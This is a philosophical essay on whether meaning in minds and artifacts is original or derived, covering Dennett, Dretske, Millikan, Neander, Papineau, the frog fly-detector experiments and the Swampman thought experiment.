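Genes are an odd final source for all meaning, because they can't represent or work out anything. Dennett agrees, and says that natural selection really does the design work, though it has no foresight and doesn't represent anything either. He still accepts the conclusion. He thinks natural selection responds to reasons without representing them, as when it favoured hearts for their pumping. He says this is original intentionality if anything is, which means the chain of borrowed meaning ends in a process that has no intentions.

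Dennett thinks our intentionality is both real and derived, and that the robot's is too. He says a shopping list in your head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper.

Someone who is certain that human thoughts have original intentionality can reject the first premise because it leads to a conclusion they consider false. But that premise was also the reason for denying original intentionality to the robot. To treat people and the robot differently, they would need a relevant difference between an engineer and natural selection, and an obvious candidate is that the engineer has thoughts.

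### Causing a thought and lending it a meaning

Ken Aizawa and Fred Adams use this difference in *Defending Non-Derived Content*. They find four claims in one of Dennett's essays: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only derived intentionality, that there is no distinction between the two, and that original intentionality doesn't exist. These claims don't fit together very well, because it is hard to see what "only derived" could mean if there is no distinction. Aizawa and Adams argue that Dennett fails to establish any of them for the contents of thoughts.

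Adams gave the main reason briefly in a comment on a blog post, *The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH* (2009). He thinks Dennett confuses causal derivation with semantic derivation. Something is causally derived if an earlier process produced it, and semantically derived if it means what it does because some other mind meant it that way. The first mind on Earth had causes, but there was no earlier mind from which it could have derived its meanings.

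Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, illustrate the difference with cars. You couldn't picture a car if nobody had invented one, so your mental image of a car depends historically on the inventor. It doesn't follow that the inventor's intentions make it an image of a car. Another reader of the blog post quoted a more exact version of the point from a footnote by Haugeland, who counts intentionality as derived only if it comes from the intentionality of something else *with the same content*. The encyclopedia's sentence about Napoleon's exile qualifies, because its writers believed the same thing. Your belief that it is raining doesn't get its content from a belief about the weather in your genes. Aizawa and Adams add that even if we are born knowing some things, our genes don't use that knowledge to represent anything.

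Dennett could answer that natural selection does have a kind of aboutness. The man who hoped that Jones would marry his sister didn't hope that the Mad Strangler would, even though Jones was the Mad Strangler. Dennett finds a similar sensitivity to description in biology. Certain enzymes remove errors when a cell makes proteins. They don't recognise the errors as errors, but they exist because the molecules they remove are errors, not because those molecules fit some other description. He takes this as a sign that natural selection itself "recognised" the reason.

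But ordinary causal explanations are just as sensitive to description. A bridge might collapse because a lorry was heavy and not because it was red, even if the lorry was both. That doesn't mean the bridge recognised the lorry's weight. So this answer fails, and the argument doesn't show that our intentionality is derived in the way an encyclopedia's is.

The same distinction also counts against excluding machines. Suppose that in 2250 the robot detects cracks in a dam and moves uphill. The sleeper never thought about that dam, so the robot's state can't derive its content from any such thought. By Haugeland's definition, if the state is about the dam at all, its intentionality isn't derived from the sleeper's. Adams allows for something like this when he says that a machine with a mind would need symbols that had become meaningful to it, and not only to its programmers, through its own interactions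 with its environment. Searle would still say that the robot merely follows a program, but this objection is about what programs can do and would apply equally to a robot that nobody had designed.

### What Dennett gives up

Dennett accepts two consequences of his view that many philosophers find hard to believe. One is that we have no special authority about what our own thoughts mean. The meaning of a coin detector's state can change without any change inside the detector, and if we are like the detector, the meaning of our thoughts could change without our noticing. Dennett quotes a passage from the philosopher Saul Kripke's work on Wittgenstein in which a speaker calls it bizarre to suggest that he lacks direct access to whether he means addition by "plus". Millikan calls the assumption that we have such access *meaning rationalism*, and she rejects it too.

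This consequence is less drastic than it sounds. Suppose Jones has lived among schmorses for so long that his word "horse" now refers to them. When he says "I'm thinking about a horse", he is using the word with its new meaning, so his report is still true. But he can't tell by introspection that the meaning has changed.

The other consequence is that when two interpretations fit all the facts about a system's function equally well, nothing else makes one right rather than the other. Dennett imagines a tribe that calls an explosive gas in its marshes "glug". The gas has always been methane, but the tribe knows no chemistry. When a visitor shows them acetylene, they call it glug too. They are wrong if the word means methane and right if it means any gas in the broader family that includes both. Dennett says that nothing in their past use of the word or their present dispositions settles which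 it means, so there is no answer.

Dennett thinks biology is full of such cases. Many animals, from fish to humans, have nerve cells that respond strongly to patterns symmetrical about a vertical line. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that, before there were churches and suspension bridges, the thing in nature most likely to present such a pattern was another animal facing you. The cells might therefore signal that someone is looking at you, that a predator is looking at you, that a predator, mate or rival is present, or just that there is a symmetrical pattern. Dennett doubts that there is one right answer, because evolved cells come with no designer's instructions to consult. Even a human designer's instructions wouldn't always help. If someone tries to make a pocket watch and produces something useless as a watch but superb as a paperweight, Dennett sees no deeper fact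 about which of the two it is.

Dennett's examples support a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. "Glug" may be indeterminate between methane and a wider family of gases, but it certainly doesn't mean rain. By his own account, there is a right answer about what the coin detector in Panama detects if the franchise-holder chose it to detect quarter-balboas. Millikan also accepts that what natural selection has selected for can be vague. Unlike Dennett, she thinks the facts about selection come first and our interpretations are guesses about them. On her view, the content of our thoughts could depend on functions and still usually be definite.

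Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) held that only sentences in an inner "language of thought" represent anything directly, and that they do so because of the natural purposes of the mechanisms that use them. Everything else represents only through the minds of people who use it as a sign. Tree rings, for example, have no natural purpose, so on Fodor's view they represent a tree's age only for an observer who is interested in it. Fodor later became dissatisfied with appeals to evolution and proposed that the wrong causes of a thought depend on the right ones. Dennett asked how Fodor could then know that "horse" in his own inner language means "horse" rather than "horse or anything that looks like one". Fodor could answer that he can just tell, which relies on privileged access, or he could say what the word is for, which returns him to functions.

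### Dretske's bacterium

Dretske tried to derive definite contents from functions. He agreed with Searle that the computers of his time had no access to what their symbols meant, but he didn't think this had to be true of every artifact.

Dretske began with *indication*, a relation that can't be false. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor if, given the ringing and the normal background conditions, the probability that there is a visitor is one. The visitor doesn't have to cause the ringing, since a common cause can also connect two things reliably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats his example of a neighbourhood where people start making doorbells out of nuts. Once squirrels begin to ring them, a ringing doorbell no longer indicates a person, and it doesn't indicate one falsely either.

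Representations can be false, so they must involve more than indication. In 1986 Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the *function* of indicating. A broken doorbell still has the function of indicating visitors, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping, so its ringing can be wrong. But the doorbell has that function because people gave it one, so its intentionality is derived. Dretske needed an indicator that had acquired its function without anyone's help.

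He considered marine bacteria that oxygen harms. They contain tiny magnets that align them with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards towards the north, so bacteria that swim along it reach the sediment on the sea floor, where there is little oxygen. If you hold a bar magnet above them, they will swim up towards the surface and die. Their magnets then seem to misrepresent where the safe water is, even though nobody gave them the function of representing it. Feser (2010) says this seems to be a naturalistic account of meaning that allows for misrepresentation.

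But Dretske saw that the magnets might instead have the function of indicating the direction of the local magnetic field. They did this correctly even when the bar magnet was there, so on this description they made no mistake. Evolutionary history doesn't settle which description is right, because the magnets indicated safe water *by* indicating the direction of the field. Whenever ancestral bacteria benefited from having safe water indicated, they also benefited from having the field's direction indicated.

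Giving the bacteria another way to detect safe water wouldn't help. Suppose they could also sense dim light, a sign of deep water. Their inner state might then have the function of indicating either magnetic north or dim light, and it could still be correct when they swam to their deaths.

The same problem arises for any state that is supposed to represent a distant object, since a pattern of light on the retina always comes between the object and the state. But people who see a chair across the room must represent more than the light, or they wouldn't try to sit on the chair.

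### What learning is supposed to add

Dretske's solution was to require that the creature can learn. A cat, for example, might have an inner state that makes it run to the kitchen. At first only the smell of food triggers the state. Then the cat learns that dinner also follows the sound of a tin-opener, and later the creak of a certain cupboard. In each case, conditioning connects the new signal to the state because running to the kitchen gets the cat fed. If the cat can go on adding signals indefinitely, there is no fixed list of smells and sounds that the state could have the function of indicating. The signals are all signs of food, so the state represents food. If a visitor makes the cupboard creak when the bowl is empty, the state wrongly represents food as being there.

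On this account, meaning also helps to explain behaviour. The inner state came to control the cat's legs *because* it indicated food, so its content helps to explain why the cat runs to the kitchen, even though the nerve signals on any particular evening depend on their physical properties alone. The coin detector's content, by contrast, explains its design only through what its designers thought about coins.

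When Dennett asked Dretske about the sleeper's robot, Dretske replied in a letter that we could in principle make an artifact that *acquired* original intentionality, but not one that had it when it was created. However well the engineers foresaw the robot's surroundings, its states would start with only the functions the engineers had assigned to them. After the robot had learned from its environment, some of those states could have meanings of their own that its design did not determine.

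On the early version of Dretske's theory, in his 1981 book, a learning period fixes a state's content. Fodor objected that Dretske couldn't separate this period from what comes after it, because there is no moment at which someone stops merely being trained to use a symbol and starts using it in earnest. He conceded that some idealisation might be allowable, but doubted that it could produce a line sharp enough to separate true from false.

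A blurred line doesn't refute the theory, since we can tell children from adults even though childhood has no sharp end. Fodor's more serious objection was that the paper you took for a cat at dusk would also have triggered the same state during training. One might reply that the teacher would have corrected the mistake. Fodor answered that the content would then depend on what the teacher intends, so the theory would explain one mind's intentionality by another's.

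Dretske's 1986 theory has a better reply to this than the 1981 version did. When a cat runs to an empty bowl, its disappointment corrects it, so no teacher needs to intend anything. But a bowl of something delicious with no nutritional value would satisfy the cat as well as dinner would, so perhaps its state represents tasty things and not food. Learning may rule out the long list of sounds and smells without settling whether the state represents food or tasty things. Slater argues more generally in *Naturalizing Semantics* that Dretske's appeal to learning doesn't secure the possibility of misrepresentation.

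Barry Loewer raised another difficulty in 1987. An animal stops learning when it dies, so the cat will only ever learn to respond to a finite list of smells and sounds. We can therefore still say that its state has the function of indicating something on that list. Loewer suggested that Dretske might appeal to signals the cat *could* have learned, but he was not sure this would work. One reason for doubt is that a cat could learn to run to the kitchen for many things, including warmth or company. To count only the signals that would have led it to food, we must already know that the state is about food.

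The learning period also has to be implausibly free of errors. If indication requires a probability of one, the state can indicate food while the cat is learning only if there is food every time the state occurs. Few animals learn under such conditions. Dretske could say that the probability is one given suitable background conditions, but then he would have to specify those conditions without mentioning states that themselves have intentionality, such as the cat's paying attention.

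### Innate states and copied ones

The learning requirement is hardest to accept for innate states. A newly hatched cuckoo looks around the nest for other eggs and tries to roll them over the edge, which removes its competitors for food, before it has had any chance to learn to do so. If content requires learning, nothing in the cuckoo can represent an egg, or mistake a pebble for one. Any part of an animal's senses that works without training would also lack content. Some psychologists also think that humans are born with a few basic concepts, which the requirement would rule out. Dretske was willing to accept this consequence for thoughts. He told Dennett that he didn't think there could be innate concepts or beliefs, since we credit an animal with beliefs to explain behaviour it has learned.

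In 1988 he stopped requiring learning for a state to have content, but still required it for that content to explain what the animal does. This brings back the problem that learning was supposed to solve. If the cuckoo's innate state can represent something, we again have to ask whether it represents an egg or just a certain pattern of light.

Dennett's more general objection was that natural selection does over many generations what conditioning does within a lifetime, which is to keep some connections and drop others according to their results. If conditioning can give a state a meaning of its own, natural selection should be able to do so too. I can't see a good way for Dretske to answer this without simply insisting that the two processes differ.

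Copying raises a similar difficulty. Suppose one robot spends two years learning to find water, and its engineers then copy its memory into a second robot. On Dretske's account, the first robot's state represents water in its own right, whereas the second robot's state begins with only the function the engineers assigned to it. Yet both robots would walk towards the same mirage for the same reason. It seems more natural to say that the copied state keeps the original's function, as a heart has the function that ancestral hearts acquired. If so, a system's state can represent something in its own right even if the system didn't do the learning itself.

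On this view, a state's standard of correctness depends on why the state was kept. The coin detector's makers kept its design because they had quarters in mind, so its standard comes from their thoughts about quarters. The robot's main goal, keeping the sleeper alive, comes from the sleeper in the same way. But if the robot has its state about the cracked dam because similar states helped it avoid danger in the past, that state's standard doesn't come from the sleeper. Searle could still deny that the robot's states are about anything, but he would need a better reason than the fact that somebody built it.

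Something made for one purpose can also come to aim at another. If another robot persuades the sleeper's robot to abandon the capsule, the sleeper's robot has failed by the sleeper's standard, but it can still succeed or fail at its new plan. People who use contraception are not mistaken about what they want, even though their genes would spread more widely if they wanted something else.

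## The frog's fly detector and content from natural selection

If a state's standard of correctness depends on why the state persisted, natural selection should be able to supply a standard even for unlearned states. Philosophers have argued about this mostly with the example of a frog, which flicks out its tongue when something small moves past and usually catches an insect. The frog will also snap at a lead pellet rolled past it. We would naturally say that it mistook the pellet for a fly, but it may have registered only that something small and dark was moving, which was true.

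### What the frog's eye responds to

A frog surrounded by food that doesn't move will starve to death. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) explains that the frog chooses its food only by size and movement, and will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one.

Earlier physiologists had studied the frog's retina by switching small spots of light on and off, and found that some nerve fibres fire when a spot appears, some when it disappears, and some at both times. People generally assumed that the eye sends the brain a kind of copy of the pattern of light. Lettvin and his colleagues suspected that spots of light were the wrong test, so they showed frogs things that a frog might want to eat or escape from, along with geometrical shapes.

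The experimenters opened a small flap of bone in the frog's skull and placed a fine electrode in the optic nerve, or in the part of the brain where the nerve ends. The frog faced the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere fourteen inches across. Small magnets held objects against the inner surface, and the experimenters moved the objects by sliding a larger magnet over the outside.

Almost all the fibres were of four kinds. Some fire while a sharp edge is in the area they respond to, some fire only when an edge moves, and some fire when the light dims. The fourth kind, which made the paper famous, are the "net convexity detectors", which respond to small dark objects with a curved or pointed outline. Such a fibre didn't respond when the experimenters moved a large dark square into view side first, but it responded well when a corner came first. The best stimulus was a small object that moved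 in jerks. If the object stopped in view, the fibre kept firing until a tenth of a second of darkness stopped it. Making the light three hundred times dimmer changed the response very little.

In one demonstration, the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog, and the fibre did not respond. When they put a fly-sized object on the photograph and moved only the object, the fibre responded strongly. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together, the response disappeared.

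These fibres were later nicknamed "bug detectors", but the object on the photograph wasn't a bug. Lettvin and colleagues compare the eye to a man who watches the sky and reports the clouds to a weather station in code. Anyone trying to break the code would do better to think about clouds than about points of light, even though only light reaches the man's eyes. The comparison gives us good reason to describe the fibres as responding to small moving objects rather than spots of light, but it doesn't settle whether we should go further and say they respond to food.

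The experiments also recorded only what the fibres responded to, in frogs that were lying still. From the late 1960s the German zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert studied what toads do when they see such things. He put a toad in a glass container, moved dark cardboard bars around it, and counted how often it turned towards them. A long thin bar that moved lengthwise, as a worm does, made the toad turn again and again. When the same bar stood on end and moved sideways, the toad mostly ignored it. Ewert also recorded from nerve cells and found that those leading out of the retina did not distinguish the two cases as the toad's behaviour did, but some cells further into the brain did. Toads with damage to a region that normally inhibits those cells no longer made the distinction, and tried to catch large objects that healthy toads avoid.

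When philosophers discuss the frog, the state they have in mind is probably whatever signal the visual system as a whole sends to the mechanisms that catch prey, rather than the firing of one fibre in the optic nerve. This signal seems to depend little on learning. When Lettvin and his colleagues cut an optic nerve in a few frogs, the fibres grew back within about three months to the places in the brain where they had ended before, with each of the four kinds returning to its own layer.

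### Millikan: frog food

Ruth Millikan thinks the frog has made a mistake about the pellet. On her theory, every representation passes from a *producer*, which makes it, to a *consumer*, which responds to it. These can be different animals, as when a beaver senses danger and slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers hear the splash and dive for cover. They can also be parts of one animal. The frog's visual system produces the signal, and the mechanisms that aim and flick its tongue consume it.

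To find out what the signal means, Millikan looks at the consumer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, her reasoning about the frog goes roughly like this:

1. Frogs have prey-catching mechanisms today because such mechanisms fed their ancestors.
2. When the mechanisms succeeded in feeding an ancestor, there was food at the place and time of the signal.
3. This match between signal and food helps to explain how they succeeded.
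4. So the signal means that there is frog food there at that moment.

Millikan calls the match a *Normal* condition for the mechanism to do its job, with a capital letter because she doesn't mean "usual". Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates this with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Suppose that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the eagle calls. That might be a good arrangement, because looking up for no reason does a monkey very little harm and missing an eagle could kill it. But looking up at a cloud has never helped a monkey survive. The call persists because there was sometimes an eagle, so it means that there is an eagle, even if it is usually false.

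This improves on Dretske's theory, which required a state to be perfectly reliable while it was acquiring its function. It also begins to address the problem of distance. A pattern of light on the retina doesn't nourish a frog, so the signal seems to be about the food rather than the light. However, no frog could have caught its food without the light, and it isn't obvious why the light doesn't count as a Normal condition too.

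Frogs also need oxygen and gravity to catch anything, but nobody thinks the signal is about gravity. Some of Millikan's interpreters answer that a signal's content includes only conditions specific to that signal, which excludes gravity because it is always present. This doesn't exclude the light, which comes and goes with the fly.

Another objection is that the theory makes the content too detailed. A frog that eats an infected fly may die, and a frog that leaps out near a crow may be eaten. The meals that helped ancestral frogs survive were uninfected and took place away from crows, so the theory seems to imply that the signal means "uninfected food, with no crow about". Millikan replies that the visual system would then need the function of producing signals that match this complicated state of affairs, and it can't have that function because nothing that reaches the frog's eye carries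 the information. This reply is only partly convincing. If most flies are healthy, the sight of a fly is quite a good sign of healthy food. And if we limit the content to what the eye can pick up, we need to explain why it still includes being nutritious, since the frog can't see that either.

### Neander: small, dark and moving

Karen Neander, whose definition of function appeared earlier, thinks the frog's signal correctly represented the pellet. Her account starts with the visual system, which produces the signal. This system has what she calls *response functions*, which are functions of reacting to one thing by doing another. The frog's visual system reacts to small, dark, moving things by producing the signal. Selection favoured this reaction because such things were good to eat often enough.

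Selection can favour only a disposition that some ancestor had, and no frog's eye has ever been sensitive to nutrients. If a fly had no nutrients but kept its size, colour and movement, the frog's visual system would respond in the same way. Neander concludes that the visual system doesn't have the function of responding to food, so its signal means only that something small, dark and moving is there. The same reasoning excludes infections and crows from the signal's content.

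Neander also answers the problem of distance. The visual system responds to the fly by responding to light from it, and not the other way round. Selection therefore favoured the response to light as a means of responding to the fly. Under Neander's rule, the content is the end rather than the means, so the frog's visual state represents the fly.

Neander's theory allows the frog to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even its own legs. Neander can call that a mistake because a hand isn't small.

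| What sets off the signal | Millikan: "there is frog food" | Neander: "there is something small, dark and moving" |
|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct |
| A lead pellet | Mistaken | Correct |
| An experimenter's hand, in a frog with brain damage | Mistaken | Mistaken |

Neander defends her view mainly by arguing that it fits the science of vision. Scientists usually explain perception by saying that an animal first represents visible features, such as shape and movement, and only then, if at all, the hidden properties that go with them. Ewert's experiments with toads support this view. The cardboard bar was inedible whichever way it moved, so its shape and direction of movement can explain why the toads turned towards it in one case and ignored it in the other, but its food value can't.

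Millikan answers that we have to distinguish what a state represents from what causes it. A tortoise can't see that something is nutritious, so she asks how it could ever think "chow this way" if a state could represent only what causes it.

She and Neander are partly explaining different things. The frog snapped at this pellet because it was small, dark and moving, but to explain why frogs that snap at such things have survived and reproduced so well, you need to mention food. If we accept both descriptions, whether the frog made a mistake depends on which explanation we want, and Dennett's view that there is no deeper fact about the matter begins to look right.

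### Contents that always went together

Fodor argued in 1990 that theories of this kind can't settle what the frog's signal means. Suppose, for simplicity, that in the ponds where frogs evolved, all flies were small, dark and moving, and nothing else was. Then snapping at flies would have been the same in practice as snapping at small, dark, moving things, and equally useful. We can say that the signal's function is to detect flies or to detect small, dark, moving things. If the content depends on which description we choose, it depends on us, and the frog's state doesn't have it in its own right.

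The usual reply uses the philosopher Elliott Sober's 1984 distinction between selection *of* something and selection *for* a property. Sober described a child's toy containing balls of several sizes and a series of sieves. When you shake it, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these all happen to be green. The toy selects the green balls, but it selects them for being small, since their colour has no effect on whether they fall through. In the same way, hearts were selected for pumping blood and not for the thumping sound they make. Selection can therefore distinguish between two properties that always occur together, if only one of them caused the selection.

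In the frog's case, both the prey's appearance and its food value contributed to selection. Ancestral frogs produced the signal because the things in front of them were small, dark and moving, and they flourished because those things were nutritious. Neander gives a longer example. A gene changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin, so its blood takes up more oxygen. The antelope can then move to higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer, so it is healthier and has more young. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects, and the history of selection doesn't single out one of them as the real function.

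This problem is worse than Fodor's because it doesn't depend on a coincidence. It would remain even if half the small, dark, moving things in the pond had been specks of dirt. Nicholas Agar responds by including everything that mattered in the content, so that the signal means "small, dark, moving *food*" and a signal caused by a pellet would be a mistake. Neander and Millikan each use a principle to pick out one link in the chain, so their theories do settle the content, although Fodor claimed they didn't. But the facts about selection don't determine which of their principles to adopt.

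In 1996 Fodor turned to properties that cannot occur without each other, even in principle. Every triangle has three angles and three sides, so no animal could have benefited from detecting one without the other. Yet we can think of a figure as three-angled without thinking of it as three-sided. Defenders of selection theories have a good answer. If the two properties have exactly the same causal powers, they are arguably one property, and the two thoughts differ only in how they present it. For example, one thought might contain the concept of an angle and the other the concept of a side. If the causal powers differ, as those of a heart and a kidney do, selection can distinguish between the properties, even if every animal with one also has the other.

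### Papineau: starting from desires

David Papineau developed his theory at the same time as Millikan, but he began with desires. On his theory, a desire's content is the effect for which selection favoured it. Selection favoured hunger because it led our ancestors to get food, so hunger is a desire for food. A belief gets its content from the desires it serves. Suppose that hunger and a certain belief together make you go to the fridge, and that going there will satisfy your hunger only if there is food in the fridge. The belief's content is then that there is food in the fridge.

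Papineau puts this in a general form. If a state *R* leads to behaviour *B*, and the system that uses *R* has the purpose of achieving an end *E*, then *R* represents *C*, the condition that ensures that *B* will achieve *E*.

What *R* represents therefore depends on what *E* is. Catching an insect fills the frog's stomach, which gets nutrients into its blood, which eventually helps it reproduce. If *E* is catching insects, the signal means "flying insect". If *E* is filling the stomach, it means "stomach filler", and if *E* is reproduction, it means something like "reproduction enhancer".

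To choose between these, Papineau borrows an idea from Neander. The heart pumps blood, which circulates oxygen and keeps the animal alive. If oxygen fails to circulate because the lungs have stopped working, the heart has still done its job. Pumping is the heart's *specific function*, the most immediate of the effects for which selection favoured it. Likewise, the specific function of your desire for water is to get water into your body. It is a desire for water rather than survival because it has done its job once you drink, even if your stomach is diseased and the water does you no good.

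Papineau doesn't think that frogs have desires. Damage to one part of a frog's visual system can stop it catching prey without affecting its ability to avoid obstacles or jump away from a looming threat. Each of these abilities seems to have its own information, which the others can't use. A creature with beliefs and desires can use one belief to serve many desires, and nothing in the frog seems to work like that. But the prey-catching system still has a specific function, which Papineau says is to catch flying insects. If the frog can't swallow, or its stomach doesn't work, the prey-catching system hasn't failed. The signal therefore means that there is a flying insect in a certain direction, and the frog was wrong about the pellet.

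This argument may go further than Papineau wants. We could also say that the prey-catching system has done its job once it has caught the small, dark, moving thing, even if that thing is a lead pellet. Neander used the idea of specific functions to reach that conclusion. Papineau replies that she wrongly assumes a healthy animal's trait can't fail merely because the surroundings are unhelpful. He is right that it can. A healthy insect's camouflage fails when the insect lands on the wrong leaf. But this shows only that catching a pellet could count as a failure, not that it does.

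Critics also object that false beliefs can be useful. Some psychologists have claimed that most people overestimate their social standing, and that this benefits them by making them more enterprising. Such a belief seems to serve its function by being false. Papineau replies that a belief can have two functions, just as large earlobes might help an animal both to hear and to keep cool. The belief may keep your spirits up whether or not it is true. But it also guides your actions, and if it leads you to enter a popularity contest to win a hundred dollars, it needs to be true for you to succeed.

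The content of desires is harder to explain by natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars, wearing two carrots as horns. Probably nobody has ever wanted this before, so selection can't have favoured the desire for its effects. A desire for rain tomorrow can't bring about rain. And some desires, such as the desire to smoke, have effects that selection would hardly favour.

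Papineau can say that we build such desires out of concepts we already have, as we build new sentences out of old words. He compares this with a chameleon on a brown branch. Perhaps no chameleon has ever turned that exact shade of brown, but the colour still has the function of matching the branch, because selection favoured the mechanism for matching whatever is behind the animal. Similarly, a honeybee's dance can show other bees the direction and distance of nectar in a place that no bee has ever danced about. This helps to explain new combinations of concepts, but the concepts themselves still need contents. No genes have spread because they made people want an iPhone, so Papineau thinks that many of these contents come from learning, which is also a kind of selection. Nobody, including defenders of rival theories of content, has yet explained in detail how we came to have concepts like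 *quark* and *tomorrow*.

### The kimu and the sunrise

In 1992, Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu that seem to want one thing although selection favoured them for getting another. The kimu are colour-blind, until a mutation gives one of them a brain state that occurs when it sees red. The kimu that inherit the state enjoy it, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn. The kimu on the hills escape them, and the mutation spreads only for this reason.

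Pietroski thinks it is obvious that these kimu see red things and like looking at them. But seeking red things helped the kimu only because there were fewer snorf on the hill. On Millikan's theory, therefore, the state means something like "fewer snorf this way", and no kimu has ever represented anything as red. Pietroski points out that if you planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly approach it. A kimu alive today might never have seen a snorf, and might not recognise one in front of it.

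Millikan accepts that on her theory the kimu's state is about snorf. Carolyn Price defends her, arguing that we attribute thoughts to creatures to make sense of their behaviour, and that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing the sun rise. But many people have climbed hills for the second reason. On Neander's theory the state means "red", because the kimu's visual system responds to red and was never disposed to respond to the absence of snorf.

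Like the pellet, the flag example doesn't show which view is right, since everyone agrees that the kimu would walk towards the flag. On Millikan's theory they would be mistaken about safety, while on Neander's they would see the flag correctly, though they would die in either case.

Papineau more helpfully suggests that Pietroski has told us too little about the kimu. If the state only ever sends them uphill, away from the snorf, saying that it represents safety isn't so strange. When we imagine them enjoying the colour, we probably imagine creatures more like us, who could use the same state to find apples or avoid blood. "Red" would explain why the state was useful for all these purposes, but "fewer snorf" would not. On this view, what a state represents depends partly on how many different uses the animal has for it, and the frog's signal has only one.

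### Swampman

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined being struck by lightning while walking in a swamp. The lightning destroys his body, and at the same moment, by coincidence, other matter in the swamp forms an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and goes on writing philosophy papers, and nobody notices a difference.

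If content depends on a history of selection, Swampman has no thoughts, because he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. Only a coincidence connects him with Davidson, whereas the second robot in the earlier example had a memory that engineers copied from the first. Nearly everyone agrees that some of Swampman's thoughts could not be the same as Davidson's. He can't remember Davidson's childhood, for instance, because he wasn't there. But it is much harder to believe that he isn't right about anything when he looks at a tree and says "That's a tree".

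Some defenders of selection theories accept this result and try to make it easier to believe. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that happens to assemble a duplicate of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle on its fuel gauge doesn't move with the amount of fuel in the tank. Nobody designed this gauge to measure anything, so it isn't broken, although we would be tempted to say it is. Dretske suggests that we are making the same error about Swampman, who looks like the product of selection but isn't.

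This is plausible for the gauge but less so for Swampman, because many philosophers think that anyone whose brain is exactly like Davidson's must have the same experiences. If so, it could seem to Swampman that something red is in front of him, and it is hard to see how this could happen to a creature with no intentional states. Dretske was willing to say that Swampman has no experiences either.

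Papineau offers a different defence, comparing his theory to the claim that water is H₂O. We don't refute that claim by imagining some other liquid that fills lakes and quenches thirst. Likewise, he says, his theory is about what representation turns out to be in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. He admits that the theory would be false if a Swampman appeared.

But one can still ask why history should matter to representation. Papineau himself says that we use the idea of representation mainly to explain success. If you believe that there are lobsters in a bay, you will put your traps there, and if your belief is true, you will catch some. Swampman's traps would catch lobsters too, and we would explain his success in the same way. Papineau answers that all the representational systems that actually exist have a history of selection, and that in practice we can't work out what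 their parts do without asking what they are for. He compares the objector to someone who insists that a watch needn't have had a designer, because all that matters is that it tells the time. That may be true, but every watch has had a designer, and Papineau sees nothing to gain by pretending otherwise.

He grants, however, that someone could in principle work out how such a system operates without knowing its history. This concession suggests that history explains how representational systems came to exist, but not what makes them representational. But anyone who drops history needs another way to say that a state has gone wrong, and causal role can't provide one, as the example of the diseased heart showed.

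### The first of its kind

Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that Papineau is wrong to think there are no actual creatures like Swampman. Suppose that, long ago, a mutation gave an animal a new inner state that occurred when a predator was near and made her hide. She lived longer than her neighbours and had many offspring, who inherited the state. In the offspring, the state had a short history of selection, so it could represent predators. In their mother it had no such history, so it represented nothing, even though she hid from the same predators in the same way.

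Every kind of evolved representation must have begun with some such animal, so these cases are neither imaginary nor rare. Peters adds that appealing to gradual evolution doesn't help, because there must still have been a first representation, even if it may have differed only slightly from the state before it.

The argument answers Papineau's comparison with water, but it may be less damaging to selection theories than it looks. The first heart pumped blood before pumping was its selected function, because selection had not yet had time to favour it. Biologists can accept this odd result because the first heart kept its owner alive just as well as later ones did. A defender of selection theories can likewise say that the first predator signal was useful from the start, and that its descendants became representations because it had been useful.

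Graham Macdonald raised a related difficulty in 1989. If the mother's state didn't represent anything, selection can't have favoured it for representing predators, so it is hard to see how representation evolved. Again, one can reply that selection favoured the state because it occurred when predators were near and made the animal hide. But then whether the state represents anything makes no difference to what the animal can do. Mother and daughter behave alike, although only the daughter's state has content. That content may still help to explain why the daughter has the state.

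This consequence is much harder to accept for anyone who also thinks, as Dretske and Michael Tye do, that being conscious consists in having the right kind of content. Peters points out that on their view the first animal with a state of the right kind felt nothing, while its offspring felt something, even though they behaved in exactly the same way. Pain would then make no difference to whether an animal pulls away from something hot. This is a strong reason not to combine the two theories, but someone who holds only the selection theory can avoid the problem by giving a separate account of consciousness.

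Requiring less history would soften all these results. If learning can supply the history, Swampman could have thoughts as soon as he started to learn from his mistakes. Peters objects that this doesn't help with the simplest perceptions, because you may have to learn that the thing in front of you is a tomato, but you don't learn to see it as red and round.

In 1998 Tye proposed that a creature's states could acquire content over its lifetime. If the creature has a design, its states represent what they track in the conditions it was designed for. If it has none, they represent what they track in the place where it has settled, provided it has done well there for long enough. Swampman would not survive long if light bent so strangely around him that he badly misjudged the shapes and sizes of things. If he does survive, it is because his states fit his surroundings, and they come to represent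 those surroundings.

Peters replies with the example of an animal that runs away from harmless slithery creatures. Running away wastes energy, so the state that causes it doesn't help the animal do well, and on Tye's proposal it represents nothing. Then the slithery creatures catch a disease that would kill the animal. Running away is now useful, so the state begins to represent them, although nothing in the animal or its behaviour has changed. This is very like the example of the coin detector shipped to Panama, and a person who accepted that example might accept this one too. It is harder to accept if the state is also conscious, since we could then switch an animal's experiences on and off by infecting its neighbours. Tye later gave up the proposal and agreed with Dretske that Swampman has no experiences.

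Tye's proposal also relies on the idea of a creature doing well, and he can't explain this as doing what selection favoured, because Swampman has no history of selection. Some philosophers think staying alive can provide the standard instead, since a living thing, unlike a stone, has to keep working to hold itself together.

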